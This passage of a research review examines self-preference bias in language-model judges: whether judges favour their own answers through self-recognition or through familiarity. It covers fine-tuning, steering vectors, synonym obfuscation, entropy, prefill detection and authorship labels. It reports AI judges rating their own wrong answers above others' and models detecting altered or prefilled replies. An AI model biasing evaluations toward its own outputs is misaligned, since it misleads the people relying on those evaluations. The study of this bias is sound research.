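The model's preference for its own text rose with its ability to recognize that text, even on the dataset it had not been trained on. The relationship between the two scores is roughly linear, and the control models fall on the same line. Panickssery and colleagues concluded that the simple confounders they tested do not explain the link.

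The evidence comes mostly from GPT-3.5. The paper reports that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both passed 90% accuracy after training on 500 examples, but its detailed results show Llama 2's recognition scores after that training ranging from 0.45 to 0.79. The copy of Llama 2 trained on CNN/DailyMail changed its answer when the order of the summaries changed in more than 92% of pairs, so it had learned almost nothing about authorship.

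GPT-3.5's recognition and preference scores never differ by more than 0.10 across 16 fine-tuned copies and two test sets. We would expect scores this close if the training had taught the model to give the same answer to both questions. Both prompts present an article, two summaries and a request for "1" or "2" in the same layout, and only the wording of the request differs. After 500 examples in which the right answer was its own summary, a model might pick that summary whenever it sees this layout, whatever the question. The preference score would then rise even if the model's underlying preference had not changed.

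The controls strengthen this worry. A copy trained on CNN/DailyMail to pick the longer summary scored 0.17 on recognition and 0.19 on preference. It probably kept picking the longer summary when asked about authorship and quality, and its own summary was usually shorter. The copies that always answered "1" must fall on the line because averaging over both orders gives them 0.5 on any question.

Training can also move both scores by making a model less sensitive to position. Suppose a model chooses by position in 60% of pairs, and in the other 40% chooses its own summary four times out of five. Its score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. If training cuts the share of choices by position to 10%, the score rises to 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77, although the model's underlying recognition and preference haven't changed. Training GPT-3.5 to count vowels on XSUM had a similar effect. The share of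 pairs where its answer changed with the order of the summaries fell from 58% to 18% for recognition and from 58% to 6% for preference, and both scores rose to 0.60.

Panickssery and colleagues have a reply to part of this. If a model recognizes its own text by its length, then training it on length also changes its recognition, so the result isn't evidence for a rival cause. The low scores fit their hypothesis too, since a model that mistakes the other summary for its own should prefer that one. But then the control models would support the hypothesis almost wherever they fell on the line, so they can't do much to rule out alternatives. Asking the trained models an unrelated question in the same layout, such as which summary mentions more people, would be more informative. If those answers also shifted toward the model's own summary, the training would have taught a habit of choosing it.

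### Which way the cause runs

The link could also run in the other direction, with models recognizing their summaries because those summaries are better. Panickssery and colleagues checked whether recognition training had improved the models' writing and found that it had not. Judges gave summaries written after training an average preference of 0.46 against those written before. This average excludes some training runs that had damaged the model's writing.

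This test does not address a simpler possibility, which is that a model unable to identify its own summary may guess that it wrote the one it judges better. Its judgment of quality would then determine its recognition score, which could change even if its writing stayed the same. GPT-3.5's results on CNN/DailyMail before training are compatible with this, as it tended to prefer the other summary and was also slightly more likely to claim that one as its own.

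Panickssery and colleagues tested whether a model that is better at recognizing its own text shows more self-preference. Their experiment is usually taken to show that a model prefers a particular summary because it recognizes that summary, but on single texts they had only a correlation. For GPT-3.5 on XSUM before training, Kendall's τ between confidence in authorship and strength of preference was 0.41. This means that for two articles picked at random, there is about a 70% chance that the model prefers its own summary more strongly on the article where it is surer of its authorship.

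In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had newer models judge single texts. Each judge decided whether a text met a specific requirement, for example whether a program would pass a given test. The researchers divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own texts that failed the requirement by the rate for failed texts from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. They also asked nine judges whether they had written each text, and grouped the judges' own texts by the answer.

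On programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for texts the judges recognized and 0.72 for those they didn't. On medical conversations, it was 1.01 and 0.78. On simple formatting and wording instructions, it was 1.16 and 1.09, a difference well within the margin of error.

The ratio for unrecognized texts doesn't fit the recognition account, although the programming result looks like strong support for it. If recognition adds favoritism, a judge should treat its unrecognized texts like anyone else's, and the ratio should be about 1. It was clearly below 1 for both programming and medicine. One explanation is that judges tend to claim texts as their own when the texts look good to them. Splitting by recognition would then separate a judge's convincing failures from its unconvincing ones, and a judge is more likely to pass a convincing failure by mistake. To rule this out, researchers have to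 change whether the judge recognizes a text without changing its quality.

### Hiding who wrote the text

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) had their five main judge models answer multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, giving an option and a short reason. Each judge then compared its answer with another model's on questions that only one of them had got right. The researchers discarded verdicts that changed when the two answers were swapped. When the judge's own answer was wrong, its tendency to choose that answer correlated at 0.63 with its tendency to identify the answer as its own.

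They then had a separate model replace two words in the reason given by the judge with synonyms. Recognition fell, and the judges chose their own wrong answers less often. The paper gives exact figures for four additional judges:

| Judge | Rejected its own wrong answer: before | After | Recognized its own answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
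| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

A judge could reject the altered answer because a synonym made it worse. Mahbub and Feng tested this and found that judges that had written neither answer reacted much less to the same changes, and that human raters saw no difference in quality in 2,500 blind comparisons. So the effect depends on whether the judge wrote one of the answers, but it needn't depend on recognition. Replacing a word that a model chose with one it didn't also makes the text less predictable to that model in particular, and predictability is a rival explanation for self-preference.

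Mistral-Small's results are hard to explain by recognition. It chose its own wrong answer 73% of the time but recognized its own answers only 8% of the time. Its accuracy also gained the most from the synonyms, rising 6.7 points, while its recognition fell by 1.2 points. Unless it recognizes its text in some way that it can't report, something else caused its preference.

The synonyms also made judges less likely to choose their own answers when those were right. Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, by up to 5.4 points, and fell for three. The largest fall, 2.8 points, was for DeepSeek-V3, one of the judges that most needed correcting. It rated its own answers better than the other models' 73% of the time, but they were better only 66% of the time.

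Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Judges became better at identifying their own answers and more likely to choose them when those answers were wrong. The researchers had expected the opposite, reasoning that if a few synonyms reduce self-preference, removing all differences in style should reduce it more.

The researchers concluded that recognition works on more than one level. A judge first relies on style, but when both answers have the same style, it picks the one it agrees with, an effect they call "shared belief". On this reading, the synonyms removed the self-preference based on style, and the paraphrase exposed a preference based on content that no rewording can remove.

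On the other reading, a judge's belief about which answer is right produces both the preference and the recognition, and neither causes the other. A judge that believes option B is right will choose the answer that says B, and if asked which answer it wrote, it can reasonably infer that it wrote that one. The recognition account has to exclude this kind of third factor, which could account for much of the 0.63 correlation. On this reading, this part of self-preference is ordinary judging error. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the original setup, without the paraphrasing, for three of the judges. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave their own wrong answers 6.5 and 7.6 points less probability than they gave other models' wrong answers, while Llama-4-Scout gave its own 6.5 points more.

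Mahbub and Feng tried to separate style from belief by having the judge write a reason for the other model's option and the other model write one for the judge's option. The three stronger judges became more willing to choose the other model's correct option when they had written the reason for it. The two weaker judges moved toward the reasons written by the other model. Mahbub and Feng interpret the first result as recognition of style. But stronger models probably write better arguments, and judges that simply chose the better argument would produce the same pattern.

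In a smaller experiment, the researchers had another model restyle programs without changing what they did. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on cases where its own program was wrong rose from 23% to 55% against GPT-3.5, and from 67% to 83% against Llama-3.2-1B. Its recognition rate went from 13.6% to 14.3% against GPT-3.5 and stayed at zero against Llama-3.2-1B. The samples are tiny (the GPT-3.5 percentages match 5 and 12 out of 22), but in these comparisons self-preference fell while reported recognition did not.

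Chae and colleagues interpret their results as support for a broad version of the recognition account. Their judges rated selections of story elements, which contained none of the judges' own phrasing, and self-preference largely disappeared. Each model's selections had a statistical signature, but the researchers suggest it was too faint for the judges to notice, which would explain the result. The same result would be expected if self-preference came from models liking their own phrasing.

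### Editing a model's internal activations

Rewording a text changes many things at once. A more direct approach is to change the model's internal state and leave the text alone. As a model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Researchers can average the activations for texts that the model wrote and for texts by others, and subtract:

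v = mean(h_own) − mean(h_other),

where h stands for the activations at a given layer. The result v is a steering vector. Adding a multiple of v to the activations pushes the model toward treating a text as its own, and subtracting it does the reverse. Removing whatever part of the activations lies along v tests whether the model relies on it.

Ackerman and Panickssery built such a vector for Llama3-8B from 290 pairs of texts whose authorship the model had judged correctly. Adding or subtracting it in the middle layers made the model claim or deny authorship almost 100% of the time, no matter who had written the text. Removing it lowered the share of texts the model claimed from about 50% to under 30%. Applying the vector only to the text being read, and not to the answer, also changed which of two texts the model identified as its own.

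Adding the vector at the most effective layer didn't affect an unrelated yes-or-no task, but subtracting a large multiple of it had a modest effect. With the vector added, the model claimed to have written a news report about election lawsuits. The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other extreme were unpleasant or technical, so the vector may partly represent how much a text resembles the output of a friendly chatbot. Ackerman and Panickssery didn't measure preference, so their results show that researchers can control a model's claims of authorship, but not that these claims affect its judgments.

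Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to change the judge's preferences directly. Llama-3.1-8B compared its summaries of XSUM articles with GPT-3.5's, and a panel of three other models decided which were better. The researchers made one kind of steering vector by averaging activations, as above, and another by adjusting a vector step by step until it produced the desired choices. They tested both kinds with and without naming the model that wrote each summary. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the judge on the panel's verdicts. The table gives the share of verdicts that each method reversed. An ideal method would reverse all the verdicts in the first column and none in the other two.

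| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Justified votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged vector, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Adjusted vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Adjusted vector, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the unjustified votes, but none removed only the bias. The averaged vectors in effect turned the judge against its own summaries, reversing nearly all of its votes for itself, deserved or not, and leaving most of its votes for GPT-3.5 in place. The adjusted vector with hidden authors reversed about half of the judge's correct votes for itself and about half of those for GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning corrected fewer errors but reversed far fewer correct votes.

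The panel's labels are also doubtful in the cases that matter most, those in which it called the judge's vote for itself unjustified. Barzdukas and colleagues had people check 283 of the panel's decisions, and they agreed with 80% overall but only 44% in those cases. By that standard, more than half of the supposed bias was reasonable judgment, and reversing it made the judge worse.

The experiment also doesn't establish that the averaged vectors act on recognition. GPT-3.5 was the only other author, so a vector that makes the judge disfavor its own summaries could equally be making it disfavor any feature that separates Llama's style from GPT-3.5's. A better test would combine the two studies by adding the authorship vector from Ackerman and Panickssery to one of two texts, neither written by the model, while the model judges their quality. If the model then rated that text higher, and a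 vector for cheerful tone alone did not have the same effect, this would be much more direct evidence that identifying a text as its own makes a model prefer it.

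## Recognizing one's own text and finding it familiar

A language model shows explicit recognition of its own text when it identifies the text as its own, and implicit recognition when it processes the text differently from text by others without reporting a difference. The text is familiar to the model if the model can easily predict it. One of these can occur without the others. For example, a model might predict every word of a famous speech and still correctly attribute it to someone else.

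Most experiments on recognition and self-preference have asked models to identify who wrote a text, then compared their answers with their preferences. If a preference depends on something the model can't report, this comparison will miss it.

### Perplexity and entropy

The surprise of a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave it in advance. Suppose a model reads a three-token text and had given the tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their surprises are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the average is 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to that average:

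perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p(x_t | earlier tokens)),

where T is the number of tokens. Here it is 4, so the model did about as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Familiar text has low perplexity.

Entropy is the surprise a model should expect before it sees the next token:

H = −Σ p ln p,

summed over all possible tokens. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If one has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is only 0.06. Should the unlikely token then appear, its surprise is 4.6 nats, even though the entropy was low. Entropy therefore measures how confident the model is, and perplexity measures how well the text matches its predictions. When a model writes by sampling from its own probabilities, the two agree on average, and this is why its own text tends to be predictable to it.

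### Asking models who wrote a text

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, write stories, explanations and opinion essays. Each model produced 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. In one test, every model had to say whether it had written each text. In another, it had to pick the author from a list of the ten.

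A model that always denied authorship would be right 90% of the time in the yes-or-no test. The models' average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. Scoring below 90% doesn't prove that a model can't recognize its own texts, because one that claimed all of its own and a fifth of the others would score 82%. F1 is a better measure because it combines the share of a model's claims that are correct with the share of its own texts that it claims. The model in that example would have an F1 of 53%, and one that claimed everything would have 18%. All ten models had an F1 below 30%. GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen hardly ever claimed a text, while GLM claimed nearly half of them.

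When the models had to name a text's author, they were right 10.3% of the time on one set and 10.9% on the other, compared with 10% for random guessing. They named a GPT or Claude model in 94.0% of their answers on short texts and 97.7% on long ones, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves as the author.

Some models' written reasoning suggests why. They associated good writing with a few well-known companies. GPT-5 sometimes treated "gpt-5" as a made-up name, and in one case it reasoned that claiming authorship without certainty was a bad idea. The test therefore also measures models' knowledge of model names and how readily they claim a text. Bai and colleagues conclude that recognition is probably not the main cause of self-preference. Their results make it unlikely that self-preference depends on a judge being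 able to identify itself as the author, but the study did not measure the same models' preferences or look for implicit recognition.

Davidson and colleagues had reached a similar result in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024). In their multiple-choice test, models tended to claim whichever answer they judged best. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues found the same tendency in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026), while trying to explain why studies of recognition disagree. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety-related questions and computer code. Models recognized their own text better when they chose between two texts than when they judged one alone, and better when the texts appeared inside the user's message than when the researchers presented them as the model's own earlier replies. Performance also varied with the kind of text, and most reasoning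 models did best on the safety-related questions.

The other author's ability also had a large effect. St. Amand and colleagues, who measured ability with ratings based on people's votes, found that models identified their own text almost perfectly against much weaker models and did worse than chance against stronger ones. When models compared two texts, differences in preference accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition, depending on the kind of text. This may explain much of the disagreement between studies. In 2024, GPT-4 chose between its own summaries and those of weaker models or people. In *Know Thyself?*, models judged one text at a time, and most of the other authors were also leading models.

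Models seem to retain some ability to recognize their own text when quality is equal. When both texts appeared in a user's message, the fitted accuracy at telling a model's own text from an equally rated model's was above chance for 21 of 23 test configurations, and clearly so for 17. But a model that overrates its own text would produce the same result if it identified the text it rated higher as its own, so self-preference could be causing the apparent recognition.

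St. Amand and colleagues also trained three models to recognize their own text. The models then favored their own text more when asked about quality, by a median of 0.25 when comparing pairs and 0.07 when judging single texts. Training could also make a model rank its own answers higher on AlpacaEval, which uses a quite different prompt. This makes it less likely that the similar result from 2024 came only from a habit tied to one prompt layout, but the training may still have taught the models to choose their own text whatever the question.

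Knowing its own style doesn't seem to help a model much with the related task of telling machine text from human text. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), none of 15 models did best on its own output. Nine did better on their own output than they did on average on that of other models of the same generation, which is about what chance would produce.

### Reacting to one's own text without saying so

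Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, used prediction confidence to look for signs that models recognize their own text. They measured the entropy of a model's prediction at each token of a text, where lower entropy means a more confident prediction. They report that entropy is three to four times lower when a model continues its own text than when it continues other text.

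For Llama-3.1-70B, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages. That ratio reflects more than authorship, because web pages also differ from chat replies in format, style and subject. In a stricter comparison, five models answered the same 20 questions, and each then read all the answers as if they were its own replies. Every model had its lowest entropy on the answers it had written. Among models of about 70 billion parameters, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on a model's own answers than on the others. The gap was smaller in smaller models and roughly zero at 2 billion parameters.

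The gap also depends on training. A base model has only learned to predict text, mostly from the web, and developers then train it further to act as an assistant. G. and Lindsey followed the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 through this process:

| Training so far | Entropy on own text compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations | Lower when the text appears as the assistant's reply, higher elsewhere |
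| Direct preference optimization, on pairs of better and worse answers | Lower in all formats |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Lower in all formats, by a wider margin |

The first two kinds of further training use answers collected in advance, so a model can develop the effect without training on its own outputs. The researchers suggest that training on the assistant's side of conversations makes the model more confident on that side, so its text contains fewer surprising tokens, which further increases its confidence.

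To test the link between surprise and confidence, they added a single token to a fixed context and measured how the entropy changed. If H is the entropy before the token, S is the token's surprise and ΔH is the change in entropy, the results fit

ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β.

Entropy rises when a token is more surprising than expected and falls when it is less surprising. The sensitivity a was similar for base and assistant models. The constant β was near zero for ordinary web text but strongly negative in the chat format, where entropy fell even when a token was exactly as surprising as expected (S = H). The chat format therefore makes the model more confident, apart from any effect of predictability.

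The researchers then found directions in the model's activations that tracked surprise. Pushing the activations toward high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing them toward low surprise reduced it. Pushing along directions that tracked entropy itself barely changed the entropy of the prediction. An internal signal of surprise therefore causes part of the difference between the model's own text and other text, though G. and Lindsey have not found the whole mechanism.

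This form of implicit recognition is partly a response to familiarity. The models also didn't judge anything in these experiments, so lower entropy may have no effect on preference. The entropy gap grows with model size, as does the Qwen2.5 models' surplus preference for their own wrong answers, but many other abilities also grow with size.

Some of a model's internal signs of "self" may indicate only where a text appears in a conversation. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that 13 of 25 open models represent messages in the assistant role differently from other messages, although someone else may have written the assistant messages. A judge usually reads both candidate answers inside a user's message, so this difference would not help it tell them apart.

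### Checking a text against what the model meant to say

Developers and users can write the beginning of a model's reply and let the model continue it, which is called prefilling. G. and Lindsey told Llama-3.1-70B that its reply might have been prefilled and asked whether it had been. A typical question was "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting." The model usually selects a food before it writes a word, so a prefilled "Haggis is" may conflict with that choice. Such a beginning also raised the entropy of the rest of the reply.

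The researchers could change the model's answer by changing its apparent plan. As a model reads a question, it stores intermediate results that it uses later. The researchers replaced the stored results for the open question about food with those for a question specifically about haggis. In five subject areas where the model normally detected prefilling with probabilities from 0.56 to 0.99, this kind of swap lowered the probability to below 0.01 in four and to 0.16 in the fifth. The reverse swap made the model report prefilling when there was none.

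The replacement worked even when it was made after the model had finished its reply, so the model compares the reply with its plan only when it is about to report. The part of the replacement along the surprise and entropy directions had no effect on the report, while the rest had the full effect. At least for this task, explicit recognition uses a different mechanism from the change in entropy.

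In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did a similar experiment with Claude models. He asked the model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, put an unrelated word such as "bread" in its reply, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. When he added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's processing of the text before the reply, it more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the reply did not have this effect. Of the models tested, Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, but Lindsey describes such introspective abilities as highly unreliable.

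*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, did better, detecting altered reasoning with a balanced accuracy of 67.6%, where 50% is chance. With the most effective prompts, the model caught 95% of the alterations.

An ordinary judge can't use this method directly, because it reads the answers in a new conversation and no longer has the internal state that produced its own answer. But it could form a new plan when it reads the question and then favor the answer closest to that plan, without needing to identify who wrote it. This would resemble the preference for shared beliefs that Mahbub and Feng proposed.

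### The Assistant as a reference point

The character a model plays also affects which texts it recognizes as its own. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), Llama-3.1-70B wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles under each of 22 personas, such as a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. It then read summaries and answered "Me" or "Someone else" when asked who had written them.

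In its default role, the Assistant, the model gave "Me" a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its ordinary summaries and close to zero for human ones. The probability was 0.89 for summaries it had written as a librarian but only 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate. It gave "Me" about the same probability for summaries by its base model as for its own. The model seems to recognize text that the Assistant could have written.

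Predictability explains much of this pattern. The more the Assistant's uncertainty about a persona's text exceeded the persona's own, the less often the Assistant claimed the text (a correlation of −0.81). But it also disclaimed famous passages that were highly predictable to it, such as lines of Shakespeare. It may have identified who wrote them, which would override any effect of familiarity.

The claims are not symmetrical when the model plays other characters. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with only 0.30. Similarity between the two styles can't explain this, since it is the same in both directions. For the more distinctive characters, the best predictor was

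H_Assistant(text) − H_character(text),

or how much more uncertain the Assistant would be about the text than the character is. G. tried 22 other personas in place of the Assistant. For seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the Assistant was among the three best references. G. suggests that the model in effect asks whether its current character or the Assistant is the likelier author. The evidence for this is mostly correlational and comes from a single model.

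In this task, pushing activations toward low entropy in the part of the prompt before a summary raised the model's probability of claiming a human-written summary as its own from 0.16 to 0.71. In the prefilling experiment, signals of surprise and entropy had made no difference. Explicit recognition therefore probably relies on different mechanisms when the model judges a separate text and when it checks its current reply.

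### Whether judges favor predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favor their own text because it is familiar. They tested eight models as judges on 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. They measured bias as how much more often a judge agrees with people when people prefer its answer than when they prefer the other model's. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time in the first case and 42.5% in the second, for a bias of 0.52, the largest of the eight.

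Bias probably doesn't explain all of that gap. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of those 2,238 comparisons. When a model that usually wins loses a vote, the voter's choice is more likely to be unusual or mistaken, so even a fair judge would disagree with the voter more often.

Wataoka and colleagues computed the perplexity of both answers in each pair for the six judges whose probabilities they could read, then grouped the pairs by the difference. Within each group, they compared how often the judge chose a given answer with how often people did. Four of the six judges favored the more predictable, lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also did so in a test that used only answers by other models.

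Wataoka and colleagues then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that did not. When the difference in perplexity between the two answers was the same, four of the six judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. For all six judges, their own answers had lower perplexity on average, meaning they were more predictable. The researchers concluded that self-preference comes mainly from familiarity rather than authorship.

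The conclusion has some weak points. The perplexity analysis leaves out GPT-4, the most biased judge, because its probabilities were not available. Another judge, oasst-pythia-12b, slightly underrated its own answers, even though it favored predictable text more than people did and its own text was more predictable to it, which should have led it to overrate them. The six judges in the analysis were also early models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and may have had little ability to recognize their own text.

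Later tests suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined judges choosing between answers in different languages. The correlation between perplexity and preference was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. One judge still favored English over Chinese when the difference in perplexity was the same.

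Pombal and colleagues tested familiarity more directly. They recalculated their self-preference ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, using only the quarter of texts most predictable to each judge. The ratio was 1.48 for computer code, 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for formatting instructions. Familiarity doesn't seem to explain all of the self-preference in code. But texts within that quarter still differ in predictability, and a judge's own texts may be the most predictable of them.

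Chae and colleagues also argue against familiarity as the explanation for self-preference, because their judges did not clearly favor the story elements they had selected themselves, which should have been familiar to them. This evidence is weaker, since a judge may often choose an element whose wording it cannot easily predict.

### Telling recognition and familiarity apart

Familiarity could explain self-preference without recognition, or it could be how a model recognizes its own text, depending on what the model compares. Suppose a famous quotation has a perplexity of 1.2 for the judge and every other model, while the judge's own answer has a perplexity of 3 for the judge and 6 for the others. A judge that simply favored predictable text would prefer the quotation, but one that compared its own predictions with those of other models would identify the answer as its own, because it predicts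 that text better than they do.

A model's activations can also contain evidence of authorship that perplexity doesn't capture. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, trained a simple classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to separate the model's news summaries from human ones. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random pair of summaries correctly, with 50% as chance. When the model could see the original article, the classifier and perplexity both scored over 99%. Without the article, the classifier still scored 99.2%, while perplexity fell to 47.9%. The study compared the model's summaries only with human ones, so the classifier may be detecting machine writing in general. The model also may not use this information when it judges.

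An experiment could separate the two accounts by varying authorship and predictability independently. For each question, researchers would collect many answers from the judge and from unrelated models, all of them correct and similar in quality. They would then choose predictable and unpredictable answers from each source and have the judge compare them with the same opposing answer, in both orders. The two accounts predict different results:

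| Answer | If the judge favors predictable text | If the judge favors text it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Its own, predictable | Favored | Favored |
| Its own, unpredictable | Not favored | Favored |
| Another model's, predictable | Favored | Not favored |
| Another model's, unpredictable | Not favored | Not favored |

Unpredictable answers written by the judge itself would be hard to find. Pombal and colleagues could draw few conclusions about high-perplexity texts because the judges had written so few. Making a model choose its words more randomly would produce more, but it would also make the writing worse, and G. found that Llama stopped identifying its own summaries as its own when the randomness was very high. It would be safer to generate many answers at ordinary randomness and pick the least predictable.

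If the judge favored predictable answers by other models, it might do so because they are predictable or because it misidentified them as its own. To find out which, the researchers could tell the judge who wrote each answer. If it still favored a predictable answer when told that another model wrote it, familiarity would be the better explanation.

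## What changes when a model is told who wrote the text, or who it is

A prompt can state who wrote a text, so a judge model can treat the text as its own without recognizing it. This statement, called an authorship label, can be true or false. Researchers can show a judge the same text under different labels, which changes the stated author but not the text's quality, style or predictability. Psychologists have done something similar with people by presenting participants' own arguments to them as someone else's. Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and tell the judge which model the judge is.

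### Judging selections instead of prose

Chae and colleagues, at the Korean university KAIST, first removed writing style from the task by having ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose from a list of 200 story constraints from an earlier study. Each constraint was a single sentence about an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20 it rated most useful for one story, and did this 30 times, for a total of 300 selections across the ten models. The selections still differed enough between models that a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

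All ten models then rated all 300 selections, without labels, from 1 to 7 on four qualities: originality, coherence, "tellability" (whether the story has a point worth telling) and "dimensionality" (how much its elements depend on one another). On average, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the other models' selections, and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 higher. Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 lower. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections among the best, so much of Kimi's gap probably reflected their quality.

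To separate self-preference from quality, the researchers fitted a statistical model:

score = overall average + judge + selector + selection + β · self.

The "judge" term measures how generously a judge scores, "selector" measures how good a model's selections usually are, and "selection" measures the quality of the particular selection. "Self" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise, so β is the number of points a judge adds for its own selections. β was +0.181 with all ten judges and +0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06) without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3.

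The two excluded judges barely distinguished between selections. On every quality, at least 81% of their ratings fell on two neighboring scores. Both rated their own selections about the same as everyone else's, yet removing them lowers the estimate of self-preference because the formula adjusts for how the other judges rate each model's selections. If the other judges rate a model's selections one point below average, the model's expected rating for them is one point below its usual score. A model that gives nearly everything a 6 therefore rates its own selections a point higher than expected, and the formula counts this as self-preference.

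Chae and colleagues then put the two judges back and allowed the size of the self-preference to differ between judges. The estimate stayed at +0.181, but the interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44, so it was no longer statistically significant. Self-preference varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points. The +0.003 is an average over eight judges, so some may favor their own selections while others mark them down. This result is also consistent with an average self-preference of a few tenths of a point.

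### The same selection under two labels

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had rated almost equally when it saw no labels. Within each of the 40 pairs per judge, the overall ratings differed by at most 0.25 points, and the ratings of any single quality differed by at most 1. The judge then rated each selection separately, sometimes labeled "your own selection" and sometimes attributed to "another language model".

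The first label produced higher scores on all four qualities:

| Quality | Points added by "your own selection" |
|---|---|
| Originality | 0.53 |
| Dimensionality | 0.57 |
| Coherence | 0.29 |
| Tellability | 0.32 |
| Average of the four | 0.43 |

The averages were higher under the "own" label, and who had really made the selection made almost no difference. Under that label, the judges' own selections averaged 4.92 and other models' selections 4.91. Under the other label, the averages were 4.50 and 4.48. The researchers expected the real source to have little effect because they had matched the pairs by the judge's own ratings, but the matching can't explain the effect of the label.

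All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own than to those labeled as another model's, by from about 0.2 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.65 for the small Qwen3.6-35B. Compared with their earlier unlabeled scores, six judges both raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the "other" label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but less under the "own" label. Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label added 0.15 points and the "other" label subtracted 0.28, so about two-thirds of the gap came from lower scores for work attributed to another model.

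That split is less certain than the gap itself, because the labeled prompts, unlike the unlabeled one, also included a statement that the selector had considered these constraints the most useful for a story. That statement alone could affect the score. When it describes "your own selection", the judge may just be giving a score consistent with the opinion the prompt attributes to it.

The two labels also differ in that only one of them mentions a language model. If judges rate machine-made work lower in general, they would give lower scores under that label even without favoring themselves. A third label, such as "a person's selection", would show whether judges mark down other models in particular or everyone but themselves.

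Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals written by the same ten models, after another model had rewritten them all in a uniform style. On scales of 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It lowered feasibility by 0.12 and had no clear effect on expected effectiveness. Simple favoritism would not explain the lower feasibility score, so the label may instead have changed what kind of proposal the judge expected, making the proposals look bolder and harder to carry out.

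These experiments show that naming an author can change a score even when nothing else changes. But most judges aren't told who wrote the text, so labels alone can't explain why some of them prefer their own unlabeled answers.

### Labels that name real models

A label such as "GPT-4" conveys an author's reputation as well as its identity. If a judge has learned that GPT-4 usually writes better summaries than Llama 2, it could reasonably use the label to choose between two summaries when it can't otherwise tell which is better.

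In a 2024 experiment, Panickssery and colleagues labeled each summary in a pair with its source, either correctly or with the two labels swapped. On the XSUM articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, even when the label was wrong. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the CNN/DailyMail articles, or for Llama 2 on either collection. Panickssery and colleagues offered the result as further evidence that models prefer their own text because they recognize it. The result does suggest that telling a model who wrote a text can change its preference, but because the researchers supplied the labels, the experiment can't show that models recognize their own text without them.

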